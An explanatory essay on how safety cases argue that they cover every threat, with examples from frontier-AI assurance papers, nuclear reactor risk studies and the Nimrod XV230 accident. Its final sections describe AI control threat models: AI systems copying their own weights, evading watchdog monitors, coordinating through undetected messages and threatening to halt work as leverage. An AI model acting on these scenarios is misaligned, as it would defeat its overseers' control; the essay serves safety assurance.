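# Splitting outcomes or listing threats: how AI safety cases claim to cover every threat

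## What it means to claim that every threat is covered

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry adopted the first formal ones in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and the practice has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Older safety regulation mostly required plants and vehicles to follow fixed design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, because a developer could obey every rule without assessing the system as a whole. With a safety case, the system is presumed unsafe until its developer argues convincingly that it is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four parts that a safety case needs: an objective (how low the risk must be), arguments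 that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope that sets the conditions under which all this holds.

Since 2024 the idea has spread to work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK government's AI Security Institute has made them a research topic. For the rare and very large harms at issue, a safety case can be right about every threat it lists and still wrong about the system, because the harm may arrive by a route it leaves out. Every safety case therefore makes a completeness claim, openly or tacitly, that it has left out no threat large enough to change its conclusion.

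Experience in aviation suggests that careful engineering tends to fail at covering every threat. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a system violating its safety requirements. It traces the failures to the earlier step of checking that the requirements deal with every hazard, meaning every condition that can lead to harm. One of its examples is the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose developers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor.

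### Claims, sub-claims and evidence

Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which dates from work at the University of York in the early 1990s, a rectangle at the top holds the overall claim, or goal. Arrows lead down to sub-goals, and from those to circles, each of which refers to an item of evidence such as a test report. A parallelogram between a goal and its sub-goals holds the strategy, a short description of how the lower claims support the upper one, and ovals hold assumptions. The reference document for the notation is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body. Under its rules, an author who draws two sub-goals beneath a goal asserts that if both are true, the goal is true. The diagram only records this assertion, and the reader has to judge whether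 it is correct.

Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) has the same structure with plainer names. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a case about cyber misuse, with details invented for illustration. The top claim is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two claims support it, that the system would not give attackers extra help with conventional cyberattacks and that it poses no risk of novel ones. The claim about novel attacks rests partly on a claim that the developer will detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. That depends on three further claims, about monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and following an emergency protocol. The evidence at the bottom is a successful test of the protocol.

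*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the four main kinds of argument for frontier AI. In an inability argument, developers claim that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. In a control argument, they claim that it could not cause one given the measures around it, such as monitoring. In a trustworthiness argument, they accept that the system could cause a catastrophe but claim that it will not, because it robustly behaves as they intend. In a deference argument, they rely on the judgement of AI advisers that are at least as credible as human decision-makers. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four in this order as models become more capable.

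Whichever kind of argument a developer chooses, there are two ways to determine which threats it must address. In top-down decomposition, the author starts from the unacceptable outcomes and splits the claim that they are sufficiently unlikely into sub-claims that should together cover every way the outcomes could occur. In bottom-up enumeration, the author lists individual threats, failures or pathways and argues that each is acceptably unlikely. A pathway is one causal route from an AI system's behaviour or use to an unacceptable outcome. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* uses the same two labels for the order in which an author draws the diagram, either down from the top goal or up from evidence already in hand.

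The distinction matters because a safety case can be drawn from the top down even though its coverage comes from a list. Feakins and colleagues sketch a GSN case whose top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Directly below that goal is an examination of the hazardous events that the developer has identified. They work through two: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to have the aims its developers want. This follows what they describe as the typical order in safety engineering, where analysts identify hazards, assess and control them, and then write the results into an argument, which therefore leaves out any hazard they missed at the start.

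Starting from outcomes has its own weakness, because the argument depends on how an outcome is defined. Even a flawless decomposition leaves out harms below the threshold that the definition sets. Clymer and colleagues give thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe, whereas Buhl and colleagues speak of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. A disaster that killed 5,000 people would meet the first definition but, on deaths alone, not the second. Feakins and colleagues raise the same worry about goal misspecification, which means training a system towards the wrong aim. They ask whether it becomes a hazard only once the damage passes some number of billions, and who decides.

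### Why a split needs a side claim

Suppose the parent claim, C, is that no unacceptable outcome will occur, and the sub-claims S₁ to Sₙ are that none will occur through threat 1, through threat 2, and so on to threat n. All n sub-claims can be true and C false, since the outcome may come about in some other way. To prove C the author needs a further premise, W, that every way for the outcome to occur is among the n. The argument then has the form

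(W ∧ S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ) → C

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, call W a side claim. Logically it is another sub-claim, but they keep it separate because its purpose is to make the split valid, and because a reviewer can then challenge it directly. They reject the looser alternative, in which the sub-claims only make the parent claim likely. In their view, such a step is either fallacious or missing a sub-claim, and the gap may hide a safety flaw.

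Side claims need not concern threats. In the cyber example, the three claims about monitoring, revision and the emergency protocol establish the seven-day limit only if the activities follow one another without delay, and Barrett and colleagues include that condition in the tree. When a split divides the argument by hazard, the side claim is the completeness claim itself. Bloomfield and Rushby's strict version states that the analysts have identified all the hazards and that the split covers them both individually and in combination. Combinations matter because two conditions may each be harmless alone but dangerous together.

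A safety case can state this premise as an assumption without supporting it. The GSN standard illustrates its notation for assumptions with a strategy of arguing from the elimination of all hazards, attached to an oval that reads "All credible hazards have been identified". The standard defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". The example is there to teach the notation, so it should not be read as advice on how to argue. Bloomfield and Rushby also allow an author to leave a side claim as an explicit assumption. An open assumption is far better than a hidden one, but a case that assumes the premise has not argued for its own completeness.

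### Logic, models and search

An author who does want to argue for the side claim has three possible grounds: logic, a model of the system, or a search.

Splitting outcomes into a category and its negation is exhaustive by logic alone. Every catastrophe either involves deliberate misuse by a person or does not, so "misuse" and "not misuse" cover every case for any system, even one nobody understands. But the negative branch is defined only by what it excludes. "Not misuse" includes an AI system that pursues aims its developers never intended, a wrong answer that a hospital acts on in good faith, a faulty update that reaches millions of users at once, and anything nobody has thought of yet. An overlooked threat therefore always has a place in the tree, but the split doesn't help anyone find it or show that it is unlikely.

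Readers can also easily mistake an ordinary list for a logical division. Clymer and colleagues write that a catastrophe could come from human misuse, from AI systems acting autonomously, or from a combination of the two. If "acting autonomously" means that a system pursues some course of its own, the hospital's wrong answer fits none of the three. Bloomfield and Rushby make a related complaint that the safety commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit focus too narrowly on malign users.

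In the cyber example, the two claims under the top claim cover all cyberattacks if "novel" means every attack that is not conventional. But this negative branch is the hard part of the problem, and the evidence for it is thin. Part of its support is that no past novel attack caused losses above $1 billion in the seven days after its detection, from which the argument concludes that a novel attack with AI help will not do so either. Barrett and colleagues do not present this as a strong argument, and they point out that it considers only monetary harm. The more basic problem is that people devised the attacks in the historical record without the AI system in question.

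The side claim can instead rest on a model of the system. The author lists every component, or every control action by which one part of the system directs another, and asks how each could lead to harm. STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method of this type. A reviewer can then check the side claim by looking through the model for entries without an analysis, but this check doesn't show whether the model matches the world. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby observe that many of the worst failures of complex systems came from unexpected interactions among components that were each working correctly, often because somebody had drawn the system's boundary too narrowly. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examine, among other things,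 a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code, and they note that attacks on the assurance process itself can lead to harm. An analyst who models only the product and its users would have no component under which to list that threat.

Covering every threat is also harder for frontier AI because the largest component, the neural network, is opaque. The traditional approach to critical systems requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works and what its hazards are, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible at present for machine learning. A developer can list and examine each of the monitors, permissions and human reviewers around a model. The neural network is then a single component alongside them, although most of the behaviour that worries people originates in it.

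Bottom-up lists usually rely on the argument that competent people looked for threats and, after a while, found no more. Bloomfield and Rushby accept something close to this for conventional systems, where evidence that analysts diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis might support the side claim. For frontier AI, it is less clear which method is well accepted, and Feakins and colleagues say it is currently unclear which hazardous events a developer ought to identify. Finding no more threats is also weak evidence unless one knows how good the search was, because a careless team can also find no more.

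Clymer and colleagues face this problem in the inability argument. In that argument, a red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists strategies that users or AI systems could use to cause a catastrophe. It then designs simpler "proxy tasks" that any system capable of those strategies should be able to perform. If the system fails the tasks even after fine-tuning (further training) aimed at them, the developer infers that it cannot carry out the strategies. Clymer and colleagues concede that the red team is unlikely to think of every strategy, so they require only that it be "sufficiently competitive" with users and AI systems at finding them. This comparative claim is easier to defend than a claim to have found every strategy, as long as the adversary is a person with ordinary resources. If the adversary is the AI system, the claim becomes harder to defend as models become more capable.

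Most actual safety cases will mix the grounds for claiming coverage, with a logical division near the top, a model of the deployment in the middle and a search for attack strategies lower down. Even when the top division is exhaustive, a poor search lower down can still miss attack strategies.

### The arithmetic of the remainder

Some of this can be put in numbers. Let b₁ to bₙ be upper bounds on the probability that each listed threat leads to an unacceptable outcome during the deployment. Let r, the remainder, be the risk from threats that no branch or list entry addresses. Then

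total risk ≤ b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ + r

The inequality holds whether or not the threats are independent, and overlap among them makes the true total smaller than the sum. A harm that occurs only when two listed threats combine belongs in the remainder, unless one of the bounds already includes it.

Clymer and colleagues use 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over a deployment period. Suppose a developer adopts that limit, lists eight threats and shows that each has a probability of at most 0.005%. Together, the listed threats contribute at most 8 × 0.005% = 0.04%. The case therefore holds only if unlisted threats contribute at most 0.06%, which is more than the total for the list, and the eight analyses provide no evidence about whether they do. Twelve unlisted threats with a probability of 0.005% each would fit within that 0.06%, but thirteen would not.

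More work on the listed threats does not help much. If the developer halves all eight bounds, the permitted remainder rises only to 0.08%. Even if the developer eliminates all eight threats, somebody still has to argue that the remainder is at most 0.1%. Splitting the tree by negation, into "misuse" and "not misuse", removes r as a separate term, but the bound on each branch must then include every threat of that kind that nobody has imagined.

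Omitting a threat also makes the system look safer if one forgets the remainder, the last term of the sum. Deleting one of the eight threats without changing the system lowers the list's total from 0.04% to 0.035%, but the risk moves into the remainder. Bloomfield and Rushby noticed the same effect in calculations of confidence, where removing a whole branch of an argument raises the calculated confidence in the top claim. They reply that, unless the branch was redundant, the split no longer proves its parent claim, so the author must repair the argument before the calculated confidence is meaningful.

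Under their "sum of doubts" rule, which has the same form as the inequality, doubt about a parent claim is at most the sum of the doubts about its sub-claims and its side claim. Small doubts can therefore add up quickly. When Barrett and colleagues applied the rule to a fragment of the cyber case with only seven parts, they found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each part. Bloomfield and Rushby have always given little weight to the absolute values, and since August 2025 they have recommended a more precise method for general use instead.

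The remainder differs from doubt about a side claim because it also depends on how bad an omitted threat would be. Suppose reviewers see a 10% chance that the list misses a serious threat. If such a threat would bring a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, it adds 0.05% to the total, which fits within the allowance of 0.06%. If it would bring a 1% chance, it adds 0.1% and the case fails. To estimate the remainder, reviewers therefore have to judge both how likely an omission is and how bad the omitted threat would be, even though they cannot describe that threat.

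A record of safe operation can't settle the matter on its own. Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule of thumb for a system about which nothing else is known: after n hours without failure, the chance of another n hours without failure is about 50%. By that rule, after a year in which no unlisted threat materialised, the chance of one materialising in the next year would still be roughly 50%, far above 0.06%. Aircraft certification can support much stronger claims because engineers begin with strong prior confidence, based on their understanding of the design. Such confidence is scarce for frontier models. An operating record would fall even further short of a stricter objective, such as the limit in Buhl and colleagues' illustrative case of a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

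### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Even if nobody can measure the remainder, a developer can invite people to challenge the claim that it is small. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of a safety case, whether a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types. For a completeness claim, a rebutting defeater would be a threat missing from the list. An undermining defeater would be a reason to doubt the evidence, such as the lack of a biologist on the team that compiled the list. An undercutting defeater would be a reason to doubt that the evidence, though sound, supports the claim, for instance that even after a diligent search of a poorly understood system, we know little about what the search missed.

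*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal to express confidence as the number of resolved defeaters out of the number in the argument. This brings back the original problem, because an argument can score eight out of eight even if there are doubts that nobody raised. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar and Hunter (2025) sort defeaters into seven broad categories because, they say, the search for them has no structure. Such a checklist should make the search less haphazard, but it is still limited by the cases they drew it from.

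The most demanding standard for handling doubts comes from Assurance 2.0, the framework by Bloomfield and Rushby that supplied the account of side claims above. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which introduced the framework, responded in part to the trouble existing assurance cases were having with autonomous systems that use machine learning. An argument meets the standard, called indefeasibility, when its authors have considered and countered enough doubts to be confident that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. When a reviewer doubts part of the tree, they attach a defeater to it, and the argument no longer counts as sound. The developer must refute the defeater, change the argument or the system to meet it, or openly accept it as a residual doubt too small to matter. *Defeater Cards* (2026) adds that authors should record their reasons for dismissing a defeater so that later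 reviewers can audit the dismissal.

Whether a claim of completeness holds up depends much on what makes a doubt credible. "You may have missed something" applies to every safety case, so a standard that let it block one deployment would block them all. Engineers of a flight-control system can answer this doubt because they know the design almost completely and can explain why surprises are unlikely. Developers of frontier AI cannot yet give that answer, so they face a fairly specific doubt as well as the general one, because the hazards come from a component whose workings nobody understands well. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company help search for defeaters, since developers have blind spots about their own systems. Outsiders will find some threats that insiders overlooked, and each one moves from the remainder onto the list, where the developer can bound it.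 The side claim then needs a new argument for the longer list.

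## Reactor risk studies and the Nimrod aircraft

Edward Teller, who chaired the first federal committee on US reactor safety from 1947 to 1949, recalled that the committee asked each reactor's planner to imagine the worst possible accident and design equipment to prevent it. The members then tried to think of a worse one that was still plausible. A single such accident, or rebutting defeater, was enough for them to judge the planner's analysis inadequate, and a plan passed when they found none. In 1959 Clifford Beck of the Atomic Energy Commission conceded that nobody could be entirely sure such a search had covered every potential accident. *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, includes both accounts and describes the more systematic methods that analysts use today.

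### Fault trees and FMEA

A fault tree starts from one unwanted event, the top event, and works down to its causes. The causes are joined by OR gates, where any one cause is enough, or AND gates, where all of them must occur together. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) instead works up from the components. For each component, the analyst lists the ways it can fail and traces the effect of each failure on the system.

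Consider an invented emergency cooling system for a reactor. It has two pumps, A and B, either of which can supply enough water alone. Both draw from one tank through a single valve. The top event T is that no water reaches the core in an emergency. It occurs if the valve stays shut (V), or if both pumps fail:

T = V ∨ (A ∧ B)

If the valve fails to open once in 1,000 emergencies, each pump fails once in 100, and the failures are independent, then the probability of T is at most 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0011. The valve contributes ten-elevenths of that, so adding a second valve in parallel would reduce the risk far more than adding a third pump.

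An FMEA of the same system is a table:

| Component | Failure mode | Effect on the system |
|---|---|---|
| Valve | Stays shut in an emergency | No water reaches the core |
| Valve | Opens during normal running | Cold water enters hot pipework and may crack it |
| Pump A | Does not start | Pump B supplies enough water |
| Pump B | Does not start | Pump A supplies enough water |

Both methods identify the valve. The FMEA also identifies the cracked pipe, which the fault tree omits because a fault tree contains only causes of its own top event. But each pump failure looks harmless in the FMEA, which has no row for both pumps failing together. Analysts can add rows for pairs, but a plant with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. As the NRC staff acknowledge, time, budget and manpower limit how far such a search goes.

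If both pumps stand in the same basement room, and the room floods in 5 emergencies out of 1,000, the probability of T rises to as much as 0.0061. That is more than five times the first estimate, although every number in that estimate was correct. Analysts can add the flood to the fault tree as another branch under the OR gate, but only if they think of it. FMEA is less likely to help them think of it because it concentrates on single failures, and the NRC staff name common causes as one of its weaknesses. Both methods also deal badly with accidents in which no equipment has failed, such as when an operator misreads the situation and causes T by switching off two working pumps.

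### How analysts argue that their list is complete

Plant-wide studies start from a list of initiating events, which are disturbances, such as a burst pipe, a loss of outside power or an earthquake, that challenge the plant's control and safety systems and could lead to a release of radioactive material if those systems fail. For each group of similar events, the analysts draw an event tree, which branches according to whether each safety system works. They use fault trees to estimate the probability that a given system fails. An event missing from the list gets no event tree, so a reactor study's claim to be complete depends largely on that list.

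To build the list from the top, analysts find and group initiating events in a master logic diagram. The diagram looks like a fault tree but lacks a fault tree's mathematical properties. The top entry might be a release of radioactive material. The next level could divide this into releases from the reactor core, the stored spent fuel and the waste systems. Under the core, analysts list the safety functions whose loss would allow a release, which are controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat and holding the material in. Under heat removal, they list the ways of losing it, and they continue down until they reach particular events. They try to make each level complete before moving to the next.

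The upper levels of such a diagram are fairly easy to defend, because the plant has a known inventory of radioactive material and physics limits how it can escape. Lower down, the entries depend more and more on what the analysts happen to think of. The NRC staff therefore recommend combining the diagram with a bottom-up method such as FMEA, or with a hazard and operability study, in which a team asks what happens throughout the plant if a quantity such as flow, temperature or pressure departs from its normal value. The team should have at least three members and cover subjects from reactor physics to plant operations.

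The commission's staff want analysts to search for possible accidents themselves before they consult older lists. The commission's predecessor published an example list in 1966, and the commission has maintained a standard review plan for ordinary water-cooled reactors since 1975. People who start from a ready-made list tend to ask which entries apply to their plant and spend less effort looking for what the list lacks. They may also carry over assumptions from an older design. After their own search, the analysts check that their list includes every relevant event that has actually occurred, look at studies of other designs, and submit the work to independent review. Finally, they compare their set of accidents with those for similar plants and justify any differences.

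Agreement between two separate searches is evidence of completeness. Suppose a top-down search finds 40 initiating events and a bottom-up search finds 36, with 30 in common. Together they have found 46 distinct events. If the searches were independent and all events equally easy to find, the standard estimate of the true total would be 40 × 36 ÷ 30 = 48, which leaves two undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. But events that are hard to imagine tend to escape both searches, which makes the estimate too low. The NRC staff call for an exhaustive search but do not ask for such an estimate. They promise only a list that is as complete as possible, which the analysts revisit throughout the life of the plant.

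### The Reactor Safety Study and the accidents that followed

The Reactor Safety Study, which a team under Norman Rasmussen of MIT finished in 1975, was one of the earliest attempts to calculate the risk of whole plants in this way. The team analysed two American reactors, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and extended the results to a hundred reactors. They estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. For all hundred reactors together, they put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 people or more at about one in a million per year, roughly the chance of a meteorite killing that many.

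The team began its argument for completeness from the top down. A very large radioactive release could come only from melting the fuel in the core, and the fuel would melt only if the reactor produced more heat than its cooling removed. That could happen after a loss of coolant or a "transient", meaning any other disturbance that upset the balance between heat and cooling. These steps rest on physics, but the team filled in the event trees and fault trees below them from engineering knowledge, failure records and judgement.

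In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported to the NRC on the study. The group approved of the general method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and it concluded that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty in them. It also held that no set of event trees and fault trees can be complete in the mathematical sense, and that analysts can at best give reasonable assurance that whatever they left out contributes little to the risk. That assurance needs evidence from outside the trees. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

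Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room made the valve appear closed. Emergency cooling started automatically, but a gauge showing plenty of water misled the operators into cutting it back. About half of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had ranked both small leaks and human error as more important than the giant pipe break that had preoccupied regulators. But fault trees of the period dealt mainly with operators who failed to take a required action, and made little allowance for operators who interfered with a working safety system.

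The missing sequence had already occurred in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a relief valve stuck open and the operators reduced the emergency cooling, without damage to the core. The warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. A review of past events helps only if the people who hold the records pass them on and analysts recognise that a near miss could have become an accident. When the NRC reissued its standard review plan in 1981, many of the changes came from the accident at Three Mile Island.

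Analysts had listed tsunamis as a threat to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan but underestimated how high one could be. In March 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed reached roughly 14 metres. The operator, TEPCO, had prepared for about 6 metres. The water disabled the emergency generators and much of the electrical equipment, and three cores melted. TEPCO's own engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but the company treated the result as provisional and asked for further study before strengthening the plant's defences. Brainstorming new kinds of disaster would not have corrected the underestimate.

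In both accidents the fuel melted because it lost its cooling, as the upper part of the 1975 argument had assumed. The top-down division remained correct, and the mistakes were at lower levels, about what operators would do and how high the sea could rise. Fukushima also resembles the flooded pump room, because one cause disabled equipment that engineers had counted as several separate protections. The NRC staff's current guidance includes tsunamis that follow earthquakes, and events that strike several reactors on one site together.

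### Completeness uncertainty

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now calls this kind of doubt "completeness uncertainty". Its guidance on risk assessment uses the term for uncertainty about risks that an analysis leaves out, and separates it from uncertainty about numbers, such as how often a pump fails, and about models, such as how molten fuel behaves. Some omissions are deliberate, as when a study covers a reactor at full power but leaves out accidents during refuelling. Others are events that nobody has recognised.

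Analysts may leave a known event out of the detailed model if even a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its risk is tiny. They must give a technical basis for screening out an initiating event, and that basis must allow for uncertainty in the plant's design and in how people will operate it. Fukushima shows why this allowance matters, since an estimate meant to be pessimistic can still be too low.

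Analysts cannot do this kind of calculation for an event that nobody has recognised, so regulators rely on features of the plant that protect against accidents whatever their cause. One is the safety margin. If the worst accident on the list would raise the pressure in a containment building to 3 bar and engineers build it to withstand 4, the building will also survive an unlisted accident that reaches 3.5. Another is defence in depth, which means successive barriers arranged so that radioactive material escapes only if all of them fail. In a typical reactor these are the metal cladding around the fuel, the sealed cooling circuit and the containment building.

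Some invented numbers show what a barrier does to the remainder. Suppose that unlisted events melt the core once in 10,000 years, and that the containment fails in 1 of every 100 meltdowns. Large releases from unlisted events then occur once in a million years, although nobody has identified a single one of the events. But suppose that one in ten of these events also breaks the containment directly. The rate becomes

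(1/10,000) × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 1/92,000 per year

which is almost eleven times as high. Defence in depth therefore brings a completeness claim of its own, that few unrecognised events can defeat several barriers together. This is a narrower claim than that the list of initiating events is complete, and engineers can support it by physically separating the barriers and giving them different power supplies.

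New designs rely more on such protections because they have little or no operating record. The commission's independent advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, warned in 2019 that people tend to believe a new design is perfect, especially if it eliminates the main accidents of its predecessors. For novel reactors, they recommended searching systematically and without preconceptions for possible accidents. They also wanted a licensing route with extra testing and monitoring, much as for a prototype.

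Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compared nuclear power with aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five fields combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. They argue that AI developers should do the same, but that the opacity of current models makes strong guarantees hard to give. Restricting what a model can access somewhat resembles a containment building, because the restriction applies whatever the model's reason for testing it. The comparison weakens as models become more capable, because a model, unlike molten fuel, may search for a way around the barrier.

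### A hazard on the list: Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 the Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had collected in an enclosed bay and ignited on a duct carrying very hot air. The aircraft's safety case had been completed the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to its executive summary, available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the safety case from 2001. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance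 in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave added that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base, RAF Kinloss, took part in the work, and that very few people there knew the safety case existed.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards on its list "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", with some hazards in both groups. One of these was H73, the hazard that proved fatal. It was the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct, and BAE Systems had not assessed it properly. At meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ's representatives signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

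At least for the duct, the safety case listed the danger under its own number, but people misjudged it. Haddon-Cave wrote that the safety case "missed the key dangers", which sounds as if the danger was never listed. Army Technology reported that Air Commodore George Baber, who led the project team, told the inquest that the team had made mistakes in the hazard assessment, and that placing fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw".

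A completeness check would have passed H73 because the entry existed. But an open, unclassified hazard has no upper bound on its probability, so the list's total has none either, even if the analysts have closed every other entry. Rating H73 "Tolerable" replaced the missing bound with a judgement that the evidence did not support. This made the case look finished but did not make the aircraft any safer.

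The people involved could have acted without knowing exactly how fuel would escape. The review considered three possible sources: an overflow during air-to-air refuelling (rated most likely), a leaking coupling, and a fuel coupling damaged by a failure of the duct. The duct was the source of ignition in all three, so making it safe would have dealt with them all. A fire-suppression system in the bay would also have worked whatever the source of the fuel, but there was none, and the safety case did not address its absence. According to FlightGlobal, the crew did not realise at first how serious the fire was because the aircraft lacked adequate equipment for reporting one.

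Haddon-Cave thought so many people accepted the unfinished analysis largely because of a general belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", since the type had flown successfully for 30 years. But British Aerospace had fitted the permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989, so by 2004 the aircraft had flown in that form for about 15 years. By Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb, with no other evidence, 15 years without such a fire gives only about an even chance of another 15. There was also other evidence to consider, because part of the hot-air ducting on another Nimrod, XV227, ruptured in November 2004. The review said this incident should have served as a wake-up call.

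The format of a safety case can help hide this sort of failure. Haddon-Cave drew on a set of traps described by Tim Kelly of the University of York. One is a diagram containing the claim "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and a reference to the hazard log. A reviewer who accepts that claim is trusting that the log contains every important hazard and that each entry's status is correct. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* now tells project teams to keep old hazards in the log, mark them as closed, and review the log regularly. Those rules help preserve the record, but they would not have saved XV230 unless a reviewer had also questioned the evidence behind the rating of H73.

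A longer list of threats can also make a safety case less useful. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases in general, among other faults, gave trivial hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones. Analysts who add every conceivable hazard for completeness can make this worse, because each entry takes time from the few that could destroy the aircraft. He recommended keeping the documents short and renaming them "Risk Cases" so that their writers would stop assuming safety. He also wanted the services to write them in-house, with a major role for the crews and engineers who knew the aircraft's condition.

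## Two templates from 2024: outcomes first and attack scenarios first

Two papers from 2024 gave safety cases for frontier AI much of their present structure. In March, Clymer and colleagues published a general framework that begins from unacceptable outcomes. In November, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) worked out one branch in detail, the risk of cyberattack, and divided it into attack scenarios. Both are still used as starting points, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the March framework.

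### Six steps from deployment to risk

Clymer and colleagues write for a developer who wants to deploy a "macrosystem", meaning all the AI models, other software and people that the deployment needs. One example is OpenAI's millions of copies of GPT-4, together with the contractors who review flagged outputs. The developer takes six steps:

1. Define the macrosystem and the decision, for instance to give 1,000 test users access through a chat window.
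2. Replace "no catastrophe" with specific outcomes that must not occur.
3. Justify the assumptions that do not depend on how the AI systems behave.
4. Divide the macrosystem into subsystems.
5. Argue that no subsystem is likely to bring about an unacceptable outcome alone.
6. Argue that subsystems are unlikely to bring one about together.

In the worked example, one claim under "no catastrophe" is that all the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, will remain on the developer's servers. Outsiders might steal the weights without meaningful help from an AI system. Step 3 covers this risk because it depends only on the thieves' abilities and the developer's security, and auditors can test it by attacking the servers themselves. An AI system might also copy its own weights off the servers, a risk covered in steps 4 to 6. In those steps, a subsystem might be one copy of GPT-4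 and the "watchdog" models that monitor its outputs.

For subsystems acting alone, the obvious calculation gives each of n subsystems the same independent probability p of causing an unacceptable outcome, for a total of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a million copies and p at one in a million, the total is about 63%. Clymer and colleagues reject this calculation, partly because developers react to failed attempts. After one competent attempt to copy out weights, for example, a developer could withdraw every AI system until reviewers approve the safety case again. A catastrophe then requires an attempt to succeed before the developer catches any. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the developer catches it with probability c, and attempts are independent, the probability of a success before a catch is at most

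s + (1 − s − c)s + (1 − s − c)²s + … = s / (s + c)

If s is 2% and c is 38%, the result is 5%. With a 1% chance of any competent attempt during the deployment, the total risk is 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit in the earlier example. Attempts are not independent, because a system whose attempt goes unnoticed may learn how the monitoring works. Clymer and colleagues suggest allowing for this by giving the system a generous number of failed practice attempts before measuring its success rate.

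To measure s and c, developers list the best strategies available to the system, build mock environments for them and record what happens. The estimate therefore depends on how complete the list is. If an untested strategy succeeds 10% of the time and the monitors catch it 10% of the time, the system has a 50% chance of succeeding before it is caught. The total risk is then 0.5%, five times the limit. The calculation also covers only systems that pursue a catastrophe, so it leaves out accidents, such as a hospital acting in good faith on a wrong answer.

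### When subsystems act together

An outcome either involves meaningful help from another subsystem or does not, so the division between steps 5 and 6 leaves no outcome out. But within step 6, developers again have to list strategies, and Clymer and colleagues say that their own list of three is not comprehensive. Many systems might attack at once, leaving the developer no time to respond. Systems that run hospitals or power grids might threaten to stop work unless the developer helps them copy out their weights. A large group might also pool its intelligence to design a weapon that no member could design alone.

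Developers can hardly train a thousand AI systems to seize a mock company together, so the proposed tests are indirect. A coordinated attack needs a signal to begin, so developers could estimate how many illicit messages the systems could exchange without detection. They could also measure how the quality of bioweapons research changes as the number of cooperating systems rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. Developers might also argue that the systems have no tendency to misbehave together. They would then have to rule out the possible causes, such as a jailbreak (an input that defeats a model's safety training) spreading from one system to the next.

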